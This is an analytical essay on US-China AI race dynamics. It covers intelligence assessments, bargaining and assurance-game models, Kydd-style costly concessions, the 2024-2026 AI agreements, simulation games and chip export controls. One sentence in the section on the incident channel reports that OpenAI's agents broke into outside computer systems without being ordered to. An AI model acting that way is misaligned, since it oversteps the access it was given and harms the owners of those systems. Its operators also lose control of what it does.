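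OpenAI has objected to a different part of the investigation, which says that in 2017 the company's president, Greg Brockman, discussed getting governments, including those of China and Russia, to bid against one another for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would have to fund the company because not doing so would be dangerous. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that OpenAI called the magazine's account "ridiculous". In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said the company's position was that this was one of many ideas it considered. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. These responses do not address the claim about what Altman told intelligence officials.

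The official who spoke of a sales pitch is anonymous and was recalling events from several years earlier. The lack of evidence for a Chinese project also doesn't show that Altman knew there was none. He may have believed a rumour, or exaggerated the State Council's real plan of July 2017. Marantz told WNYC that Altman's pitch cast China as the villain when the subject was national security and Google when it was business. That makes the warning about China look more like a fund-raising argument than intelligence, though Altman could have been sincere about both rivals.

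The officials handled the claim well. They asked where it came from, looked for the project themselves and discounted the claim when they found nothing. A member of Congress who heard the same story at a dinner would have had no way to check it. Personal contact may also make a company's chief executive more persuasive than a written report, as it did for the foreign leaders in Yarhi-Milo's cases, although she did not study domestic lobbyists.

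### Disagreement inside governments

Officials who agree about China can still disagree about the threat because they expect different things from AI. According to Transformer, key members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance, so they restricted China's access to chips. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the administration's former chief AI official, preferred that China run its AI on American chips rather than learn to make its own chips.

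Neither view depends much on new information about the Chinese government. Much of the argument over chip sales is therefore about how soon AGI will come and what it would do, though both camps present it as an argument about China. An official who wants to settle it needs forecasts of AI progress as much as intelligence on China.

The people who assess the threat also have previous employers. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came from Scale AI. Several of the Biden officials who designed the chip controls had worked at CSET. Governments naturally hire people who know the subject, but those people may bring a former employer's assumptions with them. A new administration that replaces all of them at once can therefore reverse the policy without learning anything about the rival.

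Some American claims about China are more alarming than the evidence supports. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an advocacy report, states that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". If so, the companies urgently need better security. But a government that wanted better software for its factories would also have reason to steal the best models, so the spying would be weak evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI.

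The US intelligence agencies have been more careful in their public language. In their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A country could gain that influence by selling cheap models and robots around the world, so this judgment does not confirm a race to AGI.

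Outsiders can see much less of the debate in Beijing. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests it expects broad economic change rather than a single decisive weapon. Prominent Chinese scientists disagree with the American emphasis on scaling up language models. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. But scientists who hold this view may still think China should reach AGI first.

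There is also slight evidence of a political argument within China over AI safety. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This suggests that some people in China favour restraint and that American statements can weaken their position, but it is a single remark, and a participant speaking to an American had reason to blame Washington. The American dissents over Soviet missiles stayed secret for decades, and any Chinese equivalents are probably just as well hidden now.

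### Questions to ask of an assessment

- Who supplied the information, what would they gain if the government believed it, and does the conclusion survive without them?
- Which statements concern what the rival can do, and which concern what it wants? What evidence connects the two?
- Did the analysts estimate the rival's capabilities by assuming its aims, then use the result as evidence of those aims?
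- Is each figure a forecast or a worst case?
- If the threat were real, how likely is it that someone would have seen it by now? If it were not, what would look different?
- Who dissented, and would their employer gain if they were right?
- How much of the conclusion depends on beliefs about AI itself, and would remain whatever the rival intended?
- What evidence last changed the leader's mind about this rival, and was it anything more than a meeting?

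## Reducing uncertainty between governments

A government could answer all those questions honestly and still not know whether to fear its rival. Many of the facts it needs are known only to the rival, which may have good reasons to hide or misstate them.

### Private information

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why reasonable governments ever go to war. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to war. One of his answers was that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can often get better terms by misstating them.

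The same thing can happen in a race. Suppose, with invented figures, that leadership in AI is worth 100 and racing costs each side 10. If both governments put the American chance of winning at 70 per cent, the United States expects to gain 60 from a race (70 minus 10) and China expects to gain 20 (30 minus 10). Both could do at least as well without racing if they agreed to share the benefits, with the United States getting between 60 and 80 and China getting the rest.

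Now suppose Chinese researchers have secretly found a much cheaper way to train models, and China puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent. It will want at least 50. The United States, which doesn't know about the discovery, still wants at least 60. The two demands add up to 110, so no agreement can satisfy both sides.

China could end the disagreement by showing the Americans its method, but then American companies could copy it. If China only claimed to have such a method, the Americans would have little reason to believe it, since China would gain from saying so even if it were false. So the two governments end up racing even though neither has reasoned badly.

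Fearon also argued that even well-informed governments can fail to reach an agreement, because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later. If a slowdown let China catch up, the United States would have to rely on Chinese promises that it no longer had the lead to enforce.

### Doubt about the other side's doubts

A government that trusts its rival's motives may still race if it thinks the rival doesn't trust it. In the earlier assurance game, restraint makes sense only if the other side is at least two-thirds likely to restrain itself. Suppose American officials are 95 per cent sure that China is a security seeker, but think a security-seeking China is only 60 per cent likely to trust the United States enough to hold back. They then put the chance that China restrains itself at 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 per cent, so the United States races.

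Learning more about Chinese aims would hardly help, because complete certainty about them would raise the figure only to 60 per cent. If American officials could instead raise the chance that China trusts them from 60 to 80 per cent, the figure would rise to 76 per cent and restraint would make sense.

Leaders can go years without realizing that a rival government fears them. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that, after three years as president, he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States.

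### When civilian and military AI look alike

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) defines dual-use distinguishability as how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, a state can't be sure its rival's intentions are peaceful and is more likely to compete.

Most writers on the subject attribute the difficulty of reducing uncertainty between governments to the technology itself. Kot, in a master's thesis at Oxford, adds two features of the country that owns the technology. One is how far the state can direct private companies, since a company that must obey the government can't refuse to hand over its technology. The other is how closely civilian and military industry are connected, since shared factories and laboratories make a civilian invention more likely to be put to military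 use. The same AI chip may therefore alarm a foreign government more if one country owns it than if another does.

Kot studies one long case, American controls on exports to China since the 1990s. For most of that time, the United States approved sales for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. Meanwhile, China moved from Mao's planned economy to a system in which the state steers private capital by formal and informal means, and Xi Jinping pushed civilian and military industry closer together. American officials found it increasingly hard to tell which Chinese buyers were civilian. They gradually moved from blocking particular users to restricting the whole country, most dramatically with the chip controls of 7 October 2022.

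A Chinese official couldn't tell from the controls alone whether Washington wanted to weaken China's army or its economy. The Commerce Department justified them by pointing out that the Chinese military had used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the United States was not seeking to decouple from China. But the same chips train civilian models, and one analyst Kot quotes thought the economic damage would be far out of proportion to the stated military concerns.

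Kot finds only that China's distinguishability partly shaped how threatening its technology looked to Americans. Other things about China also alarmed Americans in the same years, including its growing navy and its conduct in the South China Sea, and it is hard to separate these causes well with a single case. Kot acknowledges that relying on one case weakens the theory, and warns against drawing too neat a contrast between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism. A Chinese analyst could ask the same two questions about American AI companies, some of which sell to the Pentagon, and might not be reassured by the answers.

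If Kot is right, China could calm some American fears by keeping its leading AI companies visibly apart from the military, without having to slow its AI development. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a way to do this by agreement, through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would make their military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Vaynman and Volpe prefer this to limits on AI itself, because inspectors would need deep access to military and economic secrets to check such limits.

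Labels can identify the military AI systems of honest states, but an unlabeled system may still be military because a state that wants to cheat can leave the label off. Labeling would also do little about AGI, because a system that can do most intellectual work can design both drugs and weapons.

### Counting AI power

Governments that understood each other's aims could still disagree about who was ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI changes the balance of power. As in the problem Fearon described, both sides in a crisis might then think they had a good chance of winning.

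Hacking makes the problem worse. If one side has secretly broken into the other's military networks, the victim enters the confrontation too confident, and the intruder can't correct the mistake without revealing the break-in and losing its access.

Americans badly miscounted Soviet missiles until they had better ways to observe them. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips if governments let them into factories and data centres. Counting would be much less useful for a training method that a few researchers could memorise, so an agreement to count chips would reduce reasonable disagreement but not end it.

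The three dangers in the paper's title are that a rival may overtake the country that starts the race, that the race may cause a war, and that people may lose control of AI. On the danger of war, Rendall and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, worry that AI might undermine nuclear deterrents by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missiles. Fearon, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could do this reliably. A defender can use decoys and move its weapons at random, and an attacker could not test its plan in advance. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A leader who wrongly expected to lose his nuclear deterrent might still attack first.

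Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They argue that the United States should work on safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their agreement with that paper adds little support for it.

### How a concession can reassure

When a government can't convince others of its intentions by talking, it can sometimes do so by making a concession. The political scientist Andrew Kydd looked for a concession large enough that an expansionist government would not make it, but small enough that a government seeking only security could survive if the other side exploited it.

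Suppose two governments divide their contest into two steps. In the first, they risk only part of the stakes, perhaps by pausing one kind of training while inspectors watch. Each sees what the other did before deciding about the rest. As in the earlier assurance game, a security seeker gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. An expansionist has the same payoffs, except that it gets 5 if it races alone. Each government thinks the other is as likely to be an expansionist as a security seeker, which is too little trust for either to restrain completely in a single step.

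If two security seekers show restraint in the first step, they will trust each other and show restraint in the second. If either government races in the first step, both race in the second. The table shows what each type can expect if security seekers on the other side start with restraint and expansionists start by racing.

| Share of the stakes in the first step | Security seeker begins with restraint | Security seeker races | Expansionist fakes restraint, then races | Expansionist races from the start |
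|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.70 | 2.15 | 3.05 | 2.45 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.90 |
| 80% | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 3.20 |

If the first step carries 30 per cent of the stakes, an expansionist government does best by holding back until its rival relaxes, so its restraint does not show that it only wants security. If the first step carries 80 per cent, even a government that only wants security races, because it would lose too much if it had misjudged its rival. At 60 per cent, the security seeker holds back and the expansionist races, so each government learns which kind of rival it has.

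If p is the initial chance that the other side is a security seeker, the share s has to satisfy

3p/(2 + 2p) ≤ s ≤ 2p/(2 − p).

For p = 0.5, that means a first step of between 50 and 67 per cent of the stakes. When p is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent, no first step works, whatever its size. Dividing the contest into steps therefore lowers the trust needed for restraint from 67 per cent to about 29 per cent.

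Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe. A government planning to invade western Europe would have needed those forces. The Soviet Union could safely give them up because it still had its nuclear weapons. Western governments could also watch the tanks leave.

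A similar concession is harder to design for AI. Each side has to be able to see the other's first step, and a secret training run is harder to detect than a tank division. The contest also has to be divisible into steps, because an early concession proves little if a sudden breakthrough at the end could decide almost everything. If the United States were seven months ahead, it could safely pause for two months whether or not it was expansionist, so China would learn little from the pause. A longer pause would be better evidence of American restraint but would carry more risk.

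One government also has to make the first offer before the two trust each other. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, observes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating at all. An American offer of mutual inspections, meant to build trust, could therefore look to Beijing like a demand to cooperate without it. Xiao, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks mutual trust in AI is unrealistic for now. The governments could instead tell each other about AI accidents and keep a channel open for crises, which would make miscalculation less likely even if they remained suspicious of each other.

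### Agreements from 2024 to September 2026

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said so together. The promise was easy to make, since the United States had already made it alone in 2022 and few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. A government that planned to break it would have made it too, because nobody inspects another country's launch software. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggest that automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground, so such cheating is conceivable. But a government could keep the promise and still race to AGI at full speed, so the promise is poor evidence for or against a race.

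The next agreement came from President Trump's summit with Xi in Washington in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a separate statement from the Chinese foreign ministry on the name of the technology.

| Subject | White House | China |
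|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Accidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) | China "respects the US side's wording" |

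The two accounts agree on everything except the name, partly because they contain so little. Neither government had to slow down, spend money or reveal secrets to agree to exchange views. An expansionist government would also have agreed, if only to learn what worried its rival. Chinese officials seemed keen to continue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun saying that China was "ready to maintain exchanges", though he could have said so whatever China's plans were.

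The incident channel could prove more useful because it concerns particular events rather than general aims. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer without anyone ordering them to. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would persuade the other that a similar break-in at a sensitive American or Chinese site was not a deliberate attack. A working channel would let the accused government explain quickly. But a government that had attacked deliberately could use the same channel to blame a runaway AI, so the explanation would need technical evidence, such as the agent's logs.

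*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the two governments had not said which incidents would count or what each would have to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the U.S. government broadcaster VOA that both would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. He thought the channel could survive a period of tension if each side could protect sensitive information.

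Setting up the channel requires almost no sacrifice, but each honest report would require a government to admit an embarrassing failure and perhaps reveal how a secret system works. If Beijing or Washington reported a serious accident that the other had not noticed, that would be much better evidence of good faith than the agreement itself, because a government acting in bad faith would report only what its rival had already found.

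### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the new dialogue and that the two sides would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a small sacrifice, because test methods can reveal what a government has learned about its own companies' models.

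Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips. The promised November exchange therefore took place if a conversation between the leaders counts. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention one. The article reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

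Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese account does not mention military decisions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The presidents may still have reached it, since leaders agree on many things in conversation that their officials leave out of the summary. But if China later put AI in charge of a weapon, Washington would have no Chinese text to cite in objecting.

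The scope is also uncertain. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and another time of "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target might break the version that covers any military decision but comply with the one that covers only major operations. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports, in Czech, that Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

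Even a precise version would have been easy for the two governments to accept in November, because it would have required no inspections or delay. Armies also have their own reasons to keep officers in charge. The agreement would be harder to keep in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A government that planned to cheat would have agreed in Shenzhen and later let its generals hand more decisions to machines, and its rival might not find out until the fighting began. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition in AI, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

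Trump and Xi put much of their trust in each other personally. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Even if Xi believed him, that assurance covers only the two years Trump has left in office.

None of these agreements would pass Kydd's test, because an expansionist government could have made all of them. They aren't evidence that either government is expansionist, since a cautious security seeker would also begin with small steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. A government would reveal more about its intentions by offering to let foreign inspectors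 check how a large data centre uses its chips, or by refusing to consider such inspections on equal terms.

### Simulated races

Researchers can use games to explore how the US-China rivalry might end, since they can't run the real one several times. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, totaling almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. They compete for researchers, data and computing power, and they can spy, negotiate, make rules or use force.

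An independent interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what they had seen repeatedly in the games. They recalled that companies usually sided with their own governments, and that the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of AI models was among the most common events. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in private. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common.

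The games also contain some evidence against the idea that only one side can win, since several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and undemocratic governments. That fits the reasoning about a decisive strategic advantage, since a government sure of surviving a rival's success has less reason to attack before it happens.

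I would give these results very little weight as forecasts. They come from three people's memories, not from a count of what happened in each game, so "often" could mean ten games or 30. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Starting a war in the game causes no real deaths, and players have little reason to protect their reputations as the session ends. Most importantly for judging intentions, someone playing the Chinese government has to rely on his own idea of what it wants, so if he thinks China is desperate to win, he will play it that way.

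The games are more useful for finding out how an agreement might fail. For example, if players repeatedly steal models while observing a pause on training, negotiators should check whether their draft treaty would allow this.

### Whether faster development would help

If uncertainty makes rivals dangerous, one response is to get through the uncertain period quickly. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI, rather than AGI itself, because governments may misjudge their rivals' abilities and intentions during that time. She suggests that a faster and more open race could steady relations by giving governments consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. Once AGI arrived, it might also improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

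Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security, and their mistakes become more serious as AI improves. Like Mueller, he also fears a first strike by a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent.

Their disagreement depends partly on how much more dangerous each year becomes when everyone hurries. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this risk, so the figures here are invented. Suppose each year of ambiguity carries a 2 per cent chance of war by miscalculation. The total chance is then about 18 per cent over ten years and about 6 per cent over three, so reaching AGI in three years would be much safer. But if hurrying raised the yearly chance above about 6.5 per cent, the three-year route would be more dangerous than the ten-year one.

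The calculation also favours Kreps's argument by assuming that the danger of war ends when AGI arrives. A government that becomes certain it has lost may be more dangerous than one that still hopes to win, as the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* found with their players. The calculation leaves out accidents and loss of control too, the dangers of haste that Brundage fears most.

Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, grant that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and make some misperceptions less likely. A country could enjoy those benefits whether AGI was developed slowly or quickly. Kreps is persuasive about openness, but governments could exchange test results or admit inspectors at any pace of development, and a slower pace would give them more time to understand what they saw. A fast race might also make them less open, since each would have more to lose by showing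 its rival a new method.

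## Telling whether belief in a race created it

An American official who wrongly believed in 2017 that China was racing to dominate AI could be right to believe it now, if American policy has since given China a reason to race. The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

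An AI race could start in much the same way. One government fears that a rival is racing, so it cuts off the rival's supply of chips. The rival had mainly wanted better factories and hospitals, but it now sees an attempt to hold it back and funds its own chip industry. The first government takes the new chip plants as proof that it was right. After a few years, officials, investors and engineers in both countries have jobs or money that depend on the race.

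### Beliefs and interests

Better information or a convincing concession can still end the race if only beliefs have changed, but may not be enough once people have come to gain from racing.

The earlier assurance game, with its payoffs of 4 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone, can represent this change. Suppose the people who decide now also gain an amount b from racing, whatever the rival does, because contracts or votes depend on it. Racing alone is then worth 3 + b and a joint race 2 + b. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is at least as good as racing when

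4p ≥ (3 + b)p + (2 + b)(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ (2 + b)/3.

When b is 0, each side needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate, as before. When b is 0.5, it needs to be 83 per cent sure, and when b is 1, it needs to be certain. Above 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and above 2 it becomes deadlock. A misperceived threat can therefore make the two sides' interests truly incompatible, even if neither began with hostile aims.

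Some Americans have acquired interests of this kind. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to outbuild China, started a hedge fund soon afterwards. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

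Laws can also come to depend on the rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use it to justify a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up rules that might slow its own developers. A company that has planned its business around weak rules would lose money if the rivalry ended. Its managers may sincerely fear China, but learning that China was not racing would be bad news for them. Reassurance from the other side would not remove that loss, though a government can sometimes compensate people who would lose from a settlement.

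### The warning of 2018

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They warned that developers could cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict could become more likely. Talk alone can be harmful, since a developer who believes a rival is hurrying has a reason to hurry too. They thought the talk had some basis. When they wrote the paper in November 2017, companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had just announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

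Talk of a race spread anyway. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and in April 2019 CNAS's *Killer Apps* described that view as commonplace in the world's capitals. The essay called the arms-race story a mistaken view of the risks from AI that created new risks.

Dario Amodei's public position also changed. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to Paul Triolo's 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*. By late 2024 Amodei was calling for limits on China's access to chips. He may have changed his mind because Chinese companies had become more capable or because he was by then running a company in the race, and his statements fit both explanations.

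Writers who share the worry of 2018 disagree about whether it has come true. Triolo wrote that a race to AGI "now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy". Transformer said only that the story could become one. In June 2026 a group at Cambridge published essays on the subject. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports their view that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. These warnings are not wholly independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also works at Cambridge and co-wrote the paper that Transformer's article was based on.

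Triolo's claim goes too far when applied to AGI. The Chinese government's plans and its use of chips suggest that it is still not mobilising the country to reach AGI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies. Those companies might have hurried just as much if nobody had mentioned China. The case is stronger that belief in a race has helped to create a contest over chips.

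### Who was answering whom

Each government describes its own moves as responses to the other's. One way to check this is to see whether a policy or its funding existed before the supposed provocation. The table gives two readings of each main step.

| Date | Step | If it answered the other side | If it was planned anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China sets a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 | The United States had been trying to widen its lead in military technology since about 2014 | China had adopted a plan for advanced industries in 2015 |
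| 2019–2021 | The White House and the Pentagon adopt AI strategies, and a national commission calls for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | China had announced its goal | The Pentagon was already seeking a technological lead |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | China's military had used supercomputers to design weapons | American experts already saw chips as a means of controlling AI |
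| October 2023 to April 2025 | The United States tightens the controls several times | Chinese companies had found ways to keep advancing | Officials expected to update the rules regularly |
| By May 2025 | China restricts exports of critical minerals | The United States had cut off chips and raised tariffs | China had passed its own export-control law in 2020 |
| January 2026 | The United States makes it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China | China could withhold minerals | The administration wanted the world to use American chips |
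| November 2026 | The United States restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Those companies were renting chips that they could not buy | The House had passed a bill on the subject in January |

The date an analyst starts from affects which country appears to have provoked the other. In an account that starts in 2017, the United States appears to be reacting to a Chinese plan, but in one that starts in 2014, when the Pentagon launched its Third Offset strategy, China appears to be reacting to an American plan. Kot goes back to the 1990s, when the United States was already trying to separate civilian buyers in China from military ones. Because an analyst can nearly always find an earlier provocation, finding one isn't enough. It helps to ask how much a government added to its existing plans after each provocation.

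The controls of October 2022 can't have been a response to the Chinese rush to build frontier models, though that is a popular explanation. They came out a month before ChatGPT, whose release some observers credit with starting the rush. Triolo traces the controls partly to an idea among AI safety researchers that governments could prevent misuse of AI by controlling computing power. In 2021 and 2022, he says, the concern shifted from misuse in general to China. Officials may still have been responding to older Chinese conduct, such as the military's use of supercomputers, so the dates do not show that the controls were unprovoked.

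The later rules look more like a spiral, since each side could truthfully say it was responding to something the other had just done. In October 2023 the Commerce Department said it was closing loopholes, and the press expected further updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In December 2024 the department issued rules to impair China's ability to make advanced chips itself (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). China had wanted to make such chips for years, but the first controls had given it a stronger reason.

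In May 2025 Washington warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American export rules. Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that Beijing threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce the warning. Companies therefore risked trouble with Washington if they bought Ascend chips and with Beijing if they refused them because of the warning.

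### The loosening and the November rule

The Commerce Department loosened its chip controls in January 2026, which would not be expected if each move simply provoked a harsher one. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips and began to judge each application separately. Under the new conditions, a supplier's total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what it shipped to users in the United States, and buyers had to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

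The loosening fitted a tacit bargain, described in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep supplying critical minerals. The bargain was already under strain by November, with American officials complaining that too few rare-earth magnets were arriving.

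On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that suppliers would need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gave Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the power of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The department also required licences for most exports of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

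The policy predated the meeting, since Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025 (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). But the House had passed the bill in January, so its passage does not explain why the administration waited until November.

Domestic politics explains the timing better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. That executive had once led Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting chips to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was being criticized for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. An official who delays to keep good relations with China can therefore damage his career, which gives the next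 official a reason to act quickly.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the Huang controversy drove the new rule. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong similarly blamed domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. Trump may instead have wanted something to bargain with, since he has often threatened or punished Beijing over technology before such meetings.

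Beijing nevertheless treated the rule as a hostile act. The commerce ministry said it went against understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. If China retaliates, Americans may see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack, because many regarded the rule as a long-overdue fix.

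### China's own chips

China's policy of chip self-sufficiency is a good case for the dating test because much of it has a public date and budget. In 2014 Beijing set up a national fund of about 139 billion yuan to invest in its chip industry. The next year, its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* called for the country to supply 70 per cent of its core components and key materials by 2025. China had begun funding greater independence eight years before the controls of October 2022.

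China set up a second fund, of about 204 billion yuan, in October 2019, five months after the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and a third, of 344 billion yuan, in May 2024. How much of the third fund was a response to the controls depends on what China would have done without them. If the funds had kept growing at their 2014 to 2019 rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, and the controls would account for only 13 per cent of it. If China would otherwise have repeated the 2014 sum, American pressure since then would account for 60 per cent. Both figures rest on assumptions, and the funds are only part of Chinese spending on chips. But even on the higher estimate, a substantial part of the programme would have existed anyway.

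The controls probably did more to change who bought Chinese chips. Nvidia still dominated China's AI chip market after Beijing had subsidized Chinese chipmakers for eight years, but within three years of the controls it had lost much of that market to them. The controls do not explain the whole change, because Chinese chips had also improved and Beijing had pressed companies to buy them. Still, Chinese AI companies had little commercial reason to choose worse chips while they could easily buy the best American ones.

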